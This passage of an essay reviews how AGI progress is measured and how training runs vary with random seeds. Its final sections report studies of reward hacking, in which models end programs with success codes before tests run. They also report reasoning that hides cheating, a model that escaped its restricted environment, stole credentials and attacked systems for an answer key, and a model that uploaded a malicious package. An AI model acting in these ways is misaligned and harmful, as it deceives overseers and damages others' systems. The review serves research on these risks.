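*Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?* (Goertzel and Wigmore, 2011) makes a related argument about tests of partial progress. Researchers could agree on tests for a finished AGI, such as passing a university course, but not on tests for being halfway there. For every intermediate test, some researchers suspected that a special-purpose program could pass it without being any closer to AGI. One example was the coffee test, in which a machine has to enter an average American house and make coffee.

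Their explanation starts from *cognitive synergy*, the hypothesis that human-level intelligence depends on several components working together. Ben Goertzel was developing OpenCog, a design of this kind that combined several memory systems, each with its own learning process. Suppose human-level AGI needs ten components. A system with all ten would reach human level, one with eight would be badly impaired, and one with six or seven could hardly do anything.

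*Tricky* cognitive synergy adds the supposition that, for any given task, some program is much simpler than any six of the ten components and does the task much better than those six would. Goertzel and Wigmore thought this plausible because a component that has to cooperate with nine others needs more internal flexibility than one built to work alone, and so is harder to make. If they are right, a simpler program will outperform the six components on every intermediate test, and a team that has built those six correctly will have no impressive results to show.

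A team on the wrong path will have nothing impressive to show either. Goertzel and Wigmore said that they had proved nothing and would welcome a good measure of partial progress, but they also advised developers not to worry much about intermediate results. *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* (2023) goes further and says that early AGI systems will "by definition" do very poorly on existing narrow benchmarks, which means that poor scores can't count as evidence for the claim.

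Evidence from human patients gives the idea some support. Tom Michael, who worked in neuropsychological assessment, commented under the post that planning depends on many brain areas working together. Tests can reliably measure a problem with planning but seldom reveal which underlying process an injury has damaged. This is evidence that human abilities depend on one another, though not that an artificial system has to be built the same way. *Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy* (2017) later made the definition more exact by restating it in category theory, as a step towards proving theorems about it. *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021) summarises the central idea as processes that can help each other when they get stuck.

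### Asking for the system's history

Loosemore agreed with most of the post but preferred to describe the problem as a mapping from mechanisms to behaviour. Developers hope the mapping is smooth, so that a small change in the mechanism will make a system slightly better. Where it is not smooth, a slightly better system may require a mechanism so different that nobody will find it.

Loosemore also suggested a way to make tests harder to cheat. A claim that a system could pass the coffee test would interest him only if the same system could show a history of learning skills up to and including that one. A program written specially to make coffee would have no such history. He called the proposal a gut feeling and doubted that he could make it more rigorous.

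Goertzel thought the approach sensible but open to the same kind of cheating. A programmer could write the finished skills into a system and have it reveal them step by step as it "matured". The record would look like development even though the system had learned nothing.

This objection defeats a history that records only performance. But a learning trajectory also includes the experience that led to each state, and an examiner with early checkpoints can test whether that experience produced the state. The examiner could take a checkpoint from before the system could make coffee, then train one copy in kitchens and another somewhere without kitchens. A program that reveals its skills on a timer would appear to learn to make coffee in both places. A more sophisticated program would reveal the skill only after it had been exposed to enough kitchens. To detect that, the examiner could use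 a coffee machine whose buttons had arbitrary functions, chosen after the developers handed over the checkpoint so that nobody could have programmed them in advance.

Goertzel's own remedy relies on the same kind of surprise. He proposed giving several systems a wide variety of unannounced tasks and watching them learn. This is a better test than a performance record, because developers cannot write in the answers to tasks they don't know about. A collection of specialised programs would also fail it, provided the tasks were varied enough. Researchers have proposed virtual preschools as one setting for such tests.

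The remedy has several weaknesses. Goertzel noted that different ways of weighting the tasks will favour different systems, so the choice of tasks partly decides which system wins. Another commenter doubted that any problem is completely new, since every problem resembles others at an abstract level. A system may therefore do well because of what it already knows, so the examiner has to measure improvement during the test as well as the final score. Secrecy is also hard to maintain. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) report that companies sometimes train on material very similar or identical to the tests, and they recommend using rephrased questions or similar but distinct ones.

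More important for the trajectory view, Goertzel's test does not require the system's history. It tests the system as it is now, with its learning switched on, so a supporter of the finished-system view can use it too. It cannot show how the system acquired the skills it already had.

### Large trained networks as evidence

Large trained networks support Loosemore's view of how people find out what a mechanism will do. OpenAI had to train and test GPT-4 to find out what it could do, because nobody had derived its abilities from its update rule.

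Large language models count against Loosemore's prediction about method. He expected researchers who began with narrow designs to make no lasting progress, and he thought the safest course was to stay as close as possible to the design of the human mind. Large language models began with the narrow task of predicting the next piece of text, and developers extended them mainly by increasing their scale and adding further training. Training adjusts the weights in small steps, and the networks have improved smoothly enough for this to work. Loosemore's defenders could fairly reply that the finished networks are full of mechanisms nobody would have designed, as he expected. However, standard methods found those mechanisms, an outcome he thought very unlikely.

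The evidence on synergy is harder to interpret. Hendrycks and colleagues measured progress toward AGI as a percentage, the kind of measure that Goertzel and Wigmore had found elusive. Their measure scores ten abilities from a theory of human intelligence and weights each at 10%. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-4 got zero for four of the ten abilities: reasoning about new problems, storing long-term memories, vision and hearing. In the ten-component illustration, a system missing four components can hardly do anything, but GPT-4 still scored 8 out of 10 for general knowledge and 6 out of 10 for reading and writing.

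This does not directly refute Goertzel and Wigmore, because they were writing about internal parts and the ten abilities are kinds of performance. Hendrycks and colleagues also observe that developers compensate for missing long-term memory by giving models very long inputs. So one ability can partly make up for another, although they consider this workaround inefficient and unsuitable for tasks that last days or weeks. They warn that a system could score 90% overall and still be severely limited by having no long-term memory, and they recommend reporting all ten scores.

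Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, replaced the ordinary average with one in which weak abilities hold down the total. For *n* scores *s*ᵢ, the generalised mean is

( (1/*n*) · Σ *s*ᵢ*ᵖ* )^(1/*p*)

With *p* = 1 this is the ordinary average. As *p* falls, low scores count for more. For scores of 90 and 10, the mean is 50 at *p* = 1, 30 in the limit at *p* = 0, and 18 at *p* = −1. Fourati averaged the results over all values of *p* from −1 to 1. This reduced GPT-4's score from 27% to 7% and GPT-5's from 58% (Fourati's figure for the ordinary average) to 24%. Since a single zero would make the mean zero whenever *p* is zero or less, Fourati replaced zeros with a tiny positive number. GPT-5's score of 16% at *p* = 0 depends on that choice.

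Fourati argued that the lower totals are more realistic because they are closer to the models' scores on difficult reasoning benchmarks. GPT-5, for example, scored about 10% or 18%, depending on the version, on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-2. But percentages on unrelated scales can be close by coincidence. The formula is also based on the assumption that weak abilities limit the whole, which is the point in dispute. When Fourati recalculated GPT-5's total with its memory score raised from zero to 30%, the total rose substantially, but only because of how the formula combines the scores. To test for synergy, researchers would need to give a model better long-term memory and measure whether its other abilities improved.

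## Experiments that repeat the same training many times

Loosemore wanted researchers to judge a mechanism by building whole systems and running them. A single run shows one end state the mechanism can produce, but not how often that state occurs. To find out, researchers repeat the training with the same architecture, update rule and data, change only the random seed, and compare the finished systems.

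If every run ends with the same property, the mechanism and the data together probably determine it, and an engineer can expect it in the next run too. If the runs differ, tests of the mechanism can at best estimate how likely a run is to produce the property.

### One hundred copies of BERT

The first experiments of this kind used invented tasks. In one from 2018, fifty networks learned to replace symbols and all scored above 99% on held-out examples, but on one set of unfamiliar examples their accuracy ranged from nearly 0% to over 90%. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, tested whether the same thing happens with ordinary English. They took BERT, a language model that Google had trained on a large amount of text, and *fine-tuned* it (trained it further) to decide whether one sentence implies another. They did this 100 separate times, changing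 only the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small classifier on top of BERT.

On held-out examples, all 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and pairs of copies gave the same answer 93.1% of the time on average. The researchers then tested whether the copies relied on a shortcut, assuming that a sentence implies any other sentence made from the same words. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs like this, accuracy ranged from 0.0% to 66.2% and averaged 19%. Guessing would have scored 50%, so most copies had picked up the shortcut to some extent. The seed strongly affected how much they relied on it.

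Whatever the seed, every copy failed on passive sentences like "The senators were helped by the managers". This does not imply "The senators helped the managers", but no copy scored above 4% at recognizing that such inferences are invalid. Someone who had tested a few copies could have predicted that the next one would fail on passives, but not how it would do when the subject and object were swapped.

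*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2022; first released in 2020) named the general problem. It calls a training procedure *underspecified* if the procedure can return many different systems that do equally well on held-out data from the training source. The paper identifies this as a key reason why systems perform unexpectedly badly in real use, since developers often treat such systems as interchangeable. An underspecified procedure can still have a PAC guarantee, which would hold for all 100 copies.

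### Noise from the test itself

Two runs can also get different scores because the test set is small. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) trained the same image classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The best and worst networks differed by 1.4 percentage points on the 10,000 test images. Jordan then split the test images into two halves. The top quarter of networks on the first half scored only 0.02 points above average on the second, so choosing a lucky seed would have gained almost nothing on new images.

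Jordan also estimated how much the networks would differ on an unlimited supply of test images. If the networks misclassified each image at its observed rate, independently of the other images, the scores of different runs would have a standard deviation of 0.145 points. The actual figure was 0.149. Subtracting the variances leaves a standard deviation of √(0.149² − 0.145²), or about 0.03 points, that independent errors do not explain. Jordan's more exact estimate is 0.033.

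For a classifier with two classes, such as the email filter, Jordan derived a simple formula for networks that are equally good overall:

variance between runs ≈ error rate / 2*n*

Here *n* is the number of test examples. The formula assumes that the runs are *calibrated* as a group, meaning that when 30% of them label certain messages as junk, about 30% of those messages are junk. With an error rate of 5% and 1,000 test messages, the standard deviation is 0.5 points. A retrained filter that scores one point lower may therefore be no worse than the old one.

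Networks that are equally good overall make different mistakes. In Jordan's example, 36.2% of the networks classified one test image correctly, and 60.7% classified another correctly. An engineer who cares about a particular input, such as a message from the user's bank, has to test the network that will be used on that input.

The general result had two exceptions. The first was fine-tuning the larger version of BERT on one task, which was so unstable that the runs' underlying accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.08 points, compared with 0.21 for the smaller version. The second was distribution shift. Among 1,000 networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the standard deviation was 0.034 points for the usual kind of image and 0.257 for sketches. Jordan described the reason as unknown. As in McCoy and colleagues' result, runs that are almost equally good on the training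 source can differ outside it, although the effect here is much smaller.

Other sources of noise need separate checks. Many language models choose their words partly at random, and *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports that this can give a model's scores on short mathematics tests a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points, even without retraining. A robot's results also vary between attempts. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) compares several methods of training a robot arm. With one method, the arm succeeded on 3, 9, 3 and 6 of ten attempts after training with four different seeds. Repeated tests showed that the differences between seeds were real, and that they were mainly in whether the arm started to move at all. With another method, the differences between seeds were no larger than chance would produce.

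### Runs that split into two groups

An average over seeds can hide differences between individual runs. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained 200 small networks at each of many sizes to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the networks fell into two groups, one that could often do the longer sums and one that could not.

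Variation between training runs may explain *emergent* abilities, which seem to appear suddenly as models get larger. Researchers usually train only one model at each size. If the chance of success rises gradually from 40% to 60%, the most likely result changes abruptly from failure to success. Once the networks in the addition experiment were large enough for any to succeed, the proportion of successful runs and the average accuracy of those runs both rose gradually with size.

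Sceptics had argued that such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, in which one wrong digit makes a whole sum wrong. Zhao and colleagues therefore used a second score that changes smoothly. For each sum, this score was the penalty for the symbol in the correct answer to which the network gave the lowest probability. The two groups still appeared with this score.

Training a large language model from scratch 80 times would have cost too much, so the researchers started from Qwen2.5-0.5B, an open model with half a billion weights. They made 80 copies with random weights in the last attention layer and output layer, then retrained them on a mixture of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. When MMLU questions made up 5% of the mixture, most copies scored close to zero on the test. When they made up more than 20%, all the copies scored about 25%, the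 score expected from guessing, or higher. At 10%, the copies split into one group near zero and another at 25% or above.

The split also appeared in the probabilities the copies gave to the correct answers. A statistical test gave less than a 0.1% chance of such a clear split if the underlying distribution had a single peak. However, the copies near zero had failed to learn the answer format, so the split is evidence that chance can decide whether a model learns to answer multiple-choice questions, but not that chance can decide whether it knows the subject. All 80 copies also began with mostly the same weights, so the experiment does not show how much separately trained models would differ.

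The larger Qwen2.5-1.5B did not split at 10%, where all its copies did about as well as guessing or better, but it did split when the share of MMLU questions was lower. The result at 10% suggests that larger models are more reliable. However, the larger model was trained for five passes through the data and the smaller one for two, so size may not be the only reason for the difference.

In another experiment, larger networks applied rules more consistently, but they did not all learn the same rule. The networks learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted two rules. One rule moves the first auxiliary verb to the front, and the other moves the main auxiliary, as English requires. The rules give different questions for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", where the first produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" Networks with three layers applied neither rule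 consistently, and most scored around 70% on sentences that distinguish the rules. Most networks with six layers scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they always moved the first auxiliary.

### A speech model and its fairness gaps

In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) studied a system much closer to a commercial product. They fine-tuned Granite-Speech-2B, a speech transcription model, on 460 hours of recorded English. Every run started from the same released weights, so the seed could affect only the order of the recordings and which parts of the network were randomly switched off during training (dropout).

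Six training runs with different seeds had word error rates within 0.04 percentage points of each other on held-out recordings from the training collection. On Common Voice, a separate collection of recordings, their error rates differed by up to 8.57 points. The run with the lowest error rate on the first collection had the highest on Common Voice, so a developer who chose between the six using the usual held-out test would have picked the worst model for Common Voice.

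The researchers also measured fairness gaps, meaning differences in error rate between groups of speakers. One measure is the difference between the highest and lowest group error rates, divided by the overall error rate. They trained nine models, one for each combination of three seeds and three levels of audio compression, to compare the effects of the seed and a deliberate design choice. The seed accounted for 85.3% of the variation in the gap between ethnic groups, and compression accounted for 8.3%.

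They chose this as their main measure before seeing any results, which makes it less likely that they picked it because the result was striking. But nine runs is a small number, and the results differed for other gaps. Compression accounted for 87.5% of the variation in the gender gap and 90.8% in the age gap.

Noise of the kind Jordan described does not explain these differences. Enlarging the accent test from 2,333 recordings to 8,998 made the uncertainty due to the choice of recordings nine times smaller, but the standard deviation between seeds fell only from 1.273 to 1.219, measured on the ratio of the highest group error rate to the lowest. Most of this variation between seeds followed overall accuracy, however, so it is weaker evidence about fairness than the ethnicity result.

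Increasing the training data from 460 to 960 hours of speech reduced the number of measures on which the seed had a larger effect than compression from 23 of 30 to 6. The added recordings were also more varied, so quantity alone may not explain the improvement. Increasing the data from 100 to 460 hours of similar recordings had made results differ more between seeds. Even with 960 hours, the seed accounted for 70.7% of the variation in one accent gap.

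Variation between seeds limits what engineers can conclude from comparing single runs of two designs. In the 460-hour experiment, the main fairness measure had a standard deviation of 0.108 between seeds. Two runs of the same design would therefore differ by more than 0.30 only about one time in twenty, and Ginjala and colleagues advise against drawing conclusions from smaller differences between single runs. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra, 2025) used simulation to reach a similar conclusion for medical imaging. If seeds change a method's score by about one point, a new method has to beat the old one by more than three points for anyone to be confident that it is better.

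This counts against the mechanism view and fits the finished-system view, because a test on different recordings distinguished the six speech models without any record of how they had learned.

### Predicting average loss and particular skills

Some properties of the end state are predictable before training. The best example is *loss*, the quantity that training reduces. For a language model, it is an average penalty that gets larger as the model gives less probability to the text that actually comes next. *Scaling laws* describe how loss falls as models and datasets grow. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give the most widely used form:

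loss = *ε* + *ζ* / *p*^*ι* + *η* / *d*^*κ*

*p* is the number of weights and *d* is the amount of training data. Researchers estimate the other five numbers from small models. *ε* is the loss that would remain however large the model and dataset became, and *ι* and *κ* determine how quickly the other two terms shrink. For example, if *ι* is 0.3, multiplying the number of weights by ten halves the second term.

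These laws can be very accurate. In *Predict before you train* (2026), a law for models of particle physics data predicted the loss of five later models to within 0.66%, although the largest of them used 113 times as much computation as any model used to fit the law. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) fits a law to 221 existing training runs of language models with up to four billion weights and predicts the loss of 24 larger models with an average error of about 1%.

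This is good evidence for a limited version of the mechanism view, in which knowing the mechanism and the data is enough to predict the average loss. But the prediction comes from testing smaller finished systems, and those tests have to be thorough. Lourie, Cho and colleagues had to search settings such as the size of each weight update for the best loss at each model size. They could not see any law in their small models when they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings, and the law was accurate only when they tried 256.

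Particular skills are harder to predict. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18. On the others, it showed no trend, got worse, jumped suddenly or varied too much to predict. However, *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) reports useful forecasts of success rates on one benchmark when the largest model used for the forecast had at least about a hundredth of the target model's computation.

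Evidence also links loss closely to skills, though one experiment suggests there are exceptions. Lourie, Cho and colleagues rely on an earlier finding that models trained on the same data have the same capabilities if they have the same loss, even when they differ in size or design. Where this holds, a good prediction of loss makes it much easier to predict skills. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, however, the training losses of the 80 small Qwen copies formed a single smooth peak, while their performance on MMLU split into groups. A likely reason is that the loss is an average over a huge amount of text, so one skill can be present or absent with little effect on it.

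### Larger models and small numbers of runs

Larger models vary less in some experiments. Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, trained ten seven-billion-weight language models from scratch, changing only the random seed that set the starting weights. On 13 benchmarks, the standard deviation of scores between seeds ranged from about 0.2 to 2.2 points and was generally well below the uncertainty due to the limited number of questions. But the models still did no better than chance on the standard version of MMLU, and scores cannot differ much between seeds on a skill that no model has learned. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the probabilities that models gave to each next piece of text. Late in training, these probabilities became more alike across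 seeds for larger models but not for smaller ones.

Results from later stages of training are mixed. *MLToolBench* (2026) reports three runs of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) on a model with 35 billion weights. The standard deviation was no more than one point, even on tasks unlike those in training. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tuned a model of the same size three times to reason in Greek. All three runs produced reasoning entirely in Greek, but their accuracy differed by more than 6.3 points, the largest effect of any change to the data or method that the researchers tried. As with the Qwen copies, the seed had a large effect on whether the model followed the answer format, and the proportion of answers without the required final line ranged from 3% to 41%.

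Harmful behaviour can also vary between training runs. Earlier research found that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code could make it behave badly on unrelated questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that only 2 of 12 open models showed this effect consistently across seeds, and that it was concentrated in the largest models. The result of a safety test on one fine-tuned copy may therefore not hold for the next, even when the model is large.

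Experiments with three seeds can reveal large differences between runs but are poor evidence that differences are rare. If a training procedure fails with probability *f*, the chance that *n* independent runs all succeed is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. A procedure that fails in 63% of runs would therefore succeed three times out of three 5% of the time. The failure rate that gives the same 5% chance is 11% for 25 successes out of 25 and 3% for 100 out of 100.

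Few teams can afford that many runs of a large model. *Pythia* (2023), which presents a set of language models for research, estimates that training with 25 seeds would cost about $10 million, and uses one training run per model instead. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) notes that repeated runs are uncommon even for models with one to eight billion weights. *Signal and Noise* (2025) proposes an estimate that needs only one run, based on how much the score varies among its last few checkpoints. This can measure ordinary fluctuation, but it would probably miss a split like the one in the Qwen experiment, because a single run usually ends up in only one of the groups. These experiments therefore don't show whether the largest current models vary as much as the small ones.

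### Why runs diverge

Comparing finished systems also doesn't show why they differ. McCoy and colleagues suggested that training can reach many different solutions that fit the data equally well, and that small differences at the start decide which one a network reaches, but they did not test this. Ginjala and colleagues turned off dropout and found that 78% of the standard deviation in their main fairness measure remained, so dropout was not the main cause. The most likely remaining cause is the order of the recordings, but they had not eliminated small variations in the hardware's arithmetic.

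*Reinforcement Learning for Symbolic Equation Solving* (2026) reports a similar puzzle. Some runs learned to solve several classes of equation, while others stalled and mostly solved the easiest class. The researchers checked whether parts of the stalled networks had stopped responding, whether the mix of training problems was to blame, and whether the networks had lost the ability to represent different equations separately. They found no evidence for any of these explanations.

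*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) offers a more promising lead. It used ten seeds at each of five model sizes and links the sudden appearance of a skill to the point in training when a model learns which earlier words to use. Finding that link required checkpoints saved during training as well as the finished models.

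## Observations of single training runs from start to finish

Researchers save checkpoints during a training run and give each one the same test to find out when runs diverge and what happens at that point. If a model fails at step 5,000 and passes at step 6,000, it acquired the skill somewhere in between. They can then look for other changes in that interval, or go back to the earlier checkpoint and continue its training differently.

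### Dating the arrival of a skill

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to Pythia models with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million weights. At each size, the researchers had ten runs with different seeds and 154 checkpoints from each run: the starting weights, ten from steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and one from every thousandth step up to 143,000.

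Each test is a single piece of text, *x*, with one correct continuation, *c*. In one test, the text is a string followed by the same string without its last digit, which the model has to supply. A model has the skill if, at the end of training, it gives the correct continuation a higher probability than any other. The *point of emergence* is the earliest step at which it does so, which is the smallest *t* for which

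argmaxᵧ *p*ₜ(*y* | *x*) = *c*

Here *p*ₜ stands for the model's probabilities after *t* steps, and argmax picks the continuation with the highest one.

Researchers can find when a model gained a skill with about eight tests, instead of testing all 154 checkpoints. If the finished model passes, they test the middle checkpoint, then the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on. They date the change to the midpoint between the last checkpoint that fails and the first that passes, so most dates are accurate to within 500 steps. The method relies on the model never losing a skill once it has it. The researchers checked this for their tasks, but it is not true of every behaviour.

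All ten models with 160 million weights and all ten with 410 million learned to complete the repeated string. At smaller sizes, models trained from some seeds never did. The models that succeeded learned it at widely different times, though larger models learned it earlier on average. Results were similar on three other tasks, including continuing a numbered list and working out which of two people in a sentence is receiving something.

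The probability of the correct answer stayed very low until the point of emergence and then jumped between one checkpoint and the next. Tracking this probability across checkpoints therefore gives little early warning of the change.

Baherwani and colleagues suspected that the jump came from the *attention heads*, the parts of a network that set how much each earlier piece of text contributes to processing the current one. They ran the same text through the last checkpoint before the jump and the first one after it. They then replaced the earlier model's attention patterns with the later model's, one head at a time, and ranked the heads by how much this raised the probability of the correct answer. Replacing the patterns of the top 16 heads together made up most of the difference between the two checkpoints. The earlier model therefore already had most of what the task required, apart from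 the right attention patterns.

The researchers chose the heads using the same example on which they measured the recovery, which probably inflates the result. But two further findings support the result. When they repeated the ranking on other strings with the 410-million-weight models, the sets of top heads overlapped by 23% on average, compared with about 5% for heads chosen at random. They also trained small networks on artificial tasks where the ideal attention pattern was known. On one task, a network made almost no progress in 10,000 steps, but it learned the task in under 1,000 when pushed towards the ideal pattern.

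Different strings gave different dates in the same run, so a date of this kind applies to one example rather than to a whole skill. Only seven of the ten largest models could complete every string the researchers tried. The skills tested were also elementary, and Baherwani and colleagues leave open whether the findings extend to larger models and harder tasks.

### How training carries its history

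Sevetlidis and Pavlidis offer a general account of why runs with the same design can develop differently. They say that a training procedure has *training memory* at step *t* if

P(Δ*θ*ₜ | *θ*ₜ, *b*ₜ, *H*ₜ) ≠ P(Δ*θ*ₜ | *θ*ₜ, *b*ₜ)

*θ*ₜ is the network's current weights, *b*ₜ is the batch of examples it is about to learn from, Δ*θ*ₜ is the coming change in the weights, and *H*ₜ is everything that happened earlier. Under this condition, two runs with the same weights and batch may still take different next steps because their histories differ.

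One carrier of history is the optimizer, the part of the training program that turns gradients into changes of weights. Many optimizers follow a running average of past gradients, called momentum:

*v*ₜ = *β* *v*ₜ₋₁ + (1 − *β*) *g*ₜ

where *g*ₜ is the latest gradient. The influence of any one gradient halves every log 0.5 / log *β* steps. That is about 7 steps when *β* is 0.9 and 69 steps when it is 0.99, so this memory is short. The order of the data can carry history for longer. If the program uses every example once per pass, the examples still to come depend on those it has already used.

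The route a network takes through *parameter space*, the space of all possible weight settings, affects its current weights, so it can matter even when the optimizer keeps no record of past steps. Suppose a network has a single weight, now at 4. Example A moves it halfway to 0, and example B moves it halfway to 10. Training on A then B takes the weight to 2 and then 6, whereas B then A takes it to 7 and then 3.5. If both runs continue with the same examples, and each example moves the weight halfway to its own target, the gap of 2.5 halves at every step and soon becomes negligible. In a real network the gap can grow instead, because the two runs are at points with different slopes and may be heading for different solutions.

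Sevetlidis and Pavlidis propose a test of which of these happens. An experimenter saves the complete state of a run, not just its weights, and makes two copies. One copy trains on a short segment of data, A, and then on another, B. The other copy trains on them in reverse order. Everything else stays the same. The experimenter compares the two models' outputs on a fixed set of inputs right after the swap and again at the end of training. A difference that appears only in the first comparison disappeared during later training. In a longer version, one copy receives the next one or two thousand batches in their original order and the other receives them reshuffled.

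Researchers are advised to use at least five seeds for small models and three for expensive ones. If they might report "no difference", they are also advised to state beforehand how small a difference would be negligible. The test can show whether order mattered at only one point in one kind of run, so an experimenter would have to repeat it to learn about other points.

### Four runs that developed alike

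Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, found much more regularity when they compared four language models with the same design but different starting weights and data orders. Each model had three million weights and 16 attention heads, and was trained for about 50,000 steps.

To see how the heads' roles differed, the researchers made many small random changes to each head's weights and recorded whether the changes that harmed the model's overall performance also harmed each prediction. If they did, the head probably supports that prediction; if they tended to improve it, the head probably works against it. This gave 16 numbers for each of about 260,000 predictions. At each of four checkpoints, a program drew a map that placed predictions with similar numbers close together.

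Early in training the map was a thin, unsorted body. By the end it had bands for different kinds of text, such as word endings, numbers and repeated sequences. Spaces that followed other spaces formed a fin that stuck out of the body. The fin suggests the model had developed some way of counting spaces, which nobody had noticed before. The same bands and fin appeared in all four models.

The details varied among the four models. Completing repeated sequences depended mainly on two heads in the second layer in two of the models and on one head in the other two. The heads involved were mostly different from model to model. In two models the fin broke away from the body partway through training, and in the other two it did not. Wang and colleagues examined only the first model closely. The mapping program can also distort distances, so they ignored any feature that disappeared when they changed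 the program's settings.

This doesn't contradict the Pythia results, because the map summarises a model's organisation over hundreds of thousands of predictions, while the point of emergence concerns one prediction. The mechanism and the data may determine the model's broad organisation, with chance determining which head does a job and when a particular skill appears. That gives the mechanism view some support, as does the predictability of average loss. But an engineer who built a monitor around one important head in one run could not assume that the same head would matter in the next.

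The small model also provides better evidence for early warning than the Pythia scores do. Most of the improvement in its use of earlier text came between about step 8,500 and step 17,500, but the connection between the heads responsible had been strengthening since about step 2,000. The researchers knew which heads to follow because earlier studies had identified them. In a new run, an observer would have to watch every pair of heads across the two layers. This model has only 64 such pairs, but a large model has far more.

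### Misbehaviour that followed a change in training

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that models which learned to cheat on coding tasks went on to misbehave in unrelated tests. This cheating is called *reward hacking*, because the model earns its reward without doing the task as intended. For example, it may end the program with a success code before the tests can run. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute, repeats the experiment with openly available models.

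In one version, Golechha and colleagues first trained the models on about 70,000 invented documents describing the cheats, then used reinforcement learning on coding problems that allowed the cheats. They tested the models before the reinforcement learning began and found that misbehaviour had already risen in two of the four, Olmo-32B and GPT-OSS-120B. In the 2025 study, the documents alone had not caused misbehaviour. Someone who compared only the original and finished versions of Olmo-32B might have attributed the whole change to the cheating.

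For one run of a smaller model, Olmo-7B, the researchers tested every saved checkpoint and plotted cheating and misbehaviour side by side. It became one of their most misaligned models. In a test of whether it would frame a colleague, 65% of its responses counted as misaligned, compared with 39% for a run with another seed. However, a control model that had the same training with the cheats disabled also drifted slightly towards misbehaviour, so the researchers could not be sure how much of the change in the 65% run was due to cheating. The curves alone could not have separated the effect of cheating from the effects of everything else in training, which was happening during the same steps.

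In one training run, Olmo-32B learned to cheat and then stopped, and some models forgot how to cheat and later relearned it. A search like the one Baherwani and colleagues used would miss such an episode because it begins by checking the finished model. Reading a model's written reasoning during training does not always reveal cheating either. When training included a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, some models cheated while their reasoning described honest attempts to solve the problem.

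Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, ran a much larger experiment at Anthropic. They took a checkpoint of a model the size of Claude Opus, one of the company's large models, and trained it on 80 tasks they knew to be open to cheating. In simulated cybersecurity exercises, the starting checkpoint never launched an unauthorised attack, but the trained model broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' simulated systems to obtain an answer key.

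These two checkpoints show that the change happened during training on the 80 tasks, but not at which step, or whether the cheating caused it rather than some other part of that training. Qi and colleagues conclude only that cheating is a plausible risk factor. Their most important finding for testers is that ordinary alignment tests hardly revealed the problem. The model misbehaved when there was a clear grader to satisfy and appeared well behaved otherwise.

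In September 2026 Anthropic published an investigation of a failure by its model Claude Mythos 5, which had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public software repository, during a cybersecurity exercise. The exercise was supposed to have no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. The model's reasoning repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated despite considerable evidence that they were real. Anthropic called this "biased reasoning" and looked for its origin in the model's training.

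The search did not find a single root cause. Milder forms of biased reasoning fell from 3.4% of training episodes early in reinforcement learning to 2.0% late in it, so training did not seem to be rewarding the habit. Anthropic was not tracking biased reasoning at the time. The falling rate would have been reassuring, but the finished model took severely harmful actions in 82% of runs in a later simulation of the incident, compared with about a third of runs for newer models.

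Anthropic learned more by comparing the released model with another that had branched off from the same checkpoint midway through reinforcement learning and received more alignment training. This training included deliberately impossible tasks, where the model could earn a reward only by accepting failure. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased, the shared checkpoint averaged 5.2, the released model 4.1 and the other branch 2.8. The design resembles the one Sevetlidis and Pavlidis recommend, but each branch had only one model, so some of the gap could be ordinary variation between runs.

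Anthropic's records also showed that it had trained one version of Mythos 5 with some early alignment tasks and another without them. The second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between runs, and employees found that version much more usable. Anthropic released the second version, a decision it now regrets, and thinks that leaving out the tasks probably contributed to the problem.

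### Saphra's case for explaining models by their history

Naomi Saphra has made the most general case for studying how models develop. In her interview with Quanta Magazine, she adapts the geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky's saying about biology and evolution: "Nothing makes sense in AI except in the light of stochastic gradient descent". Stochastic gradient descent is the classic procedure for training neural networks.

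Researchers often examine a finished model and find a structure that seems to explain one of its abilities. In The Gradient, Saphra points out that the structure may be vestigial, like the human tailbone, or a side effect of training that never had a function. Researchers usually check by switching the structure off and seeing whether the ability suffers. She considers this test inconclusive because the structure may interact with many other parts of the network, and because switching it off puts the network in a state it was not trained to handle.

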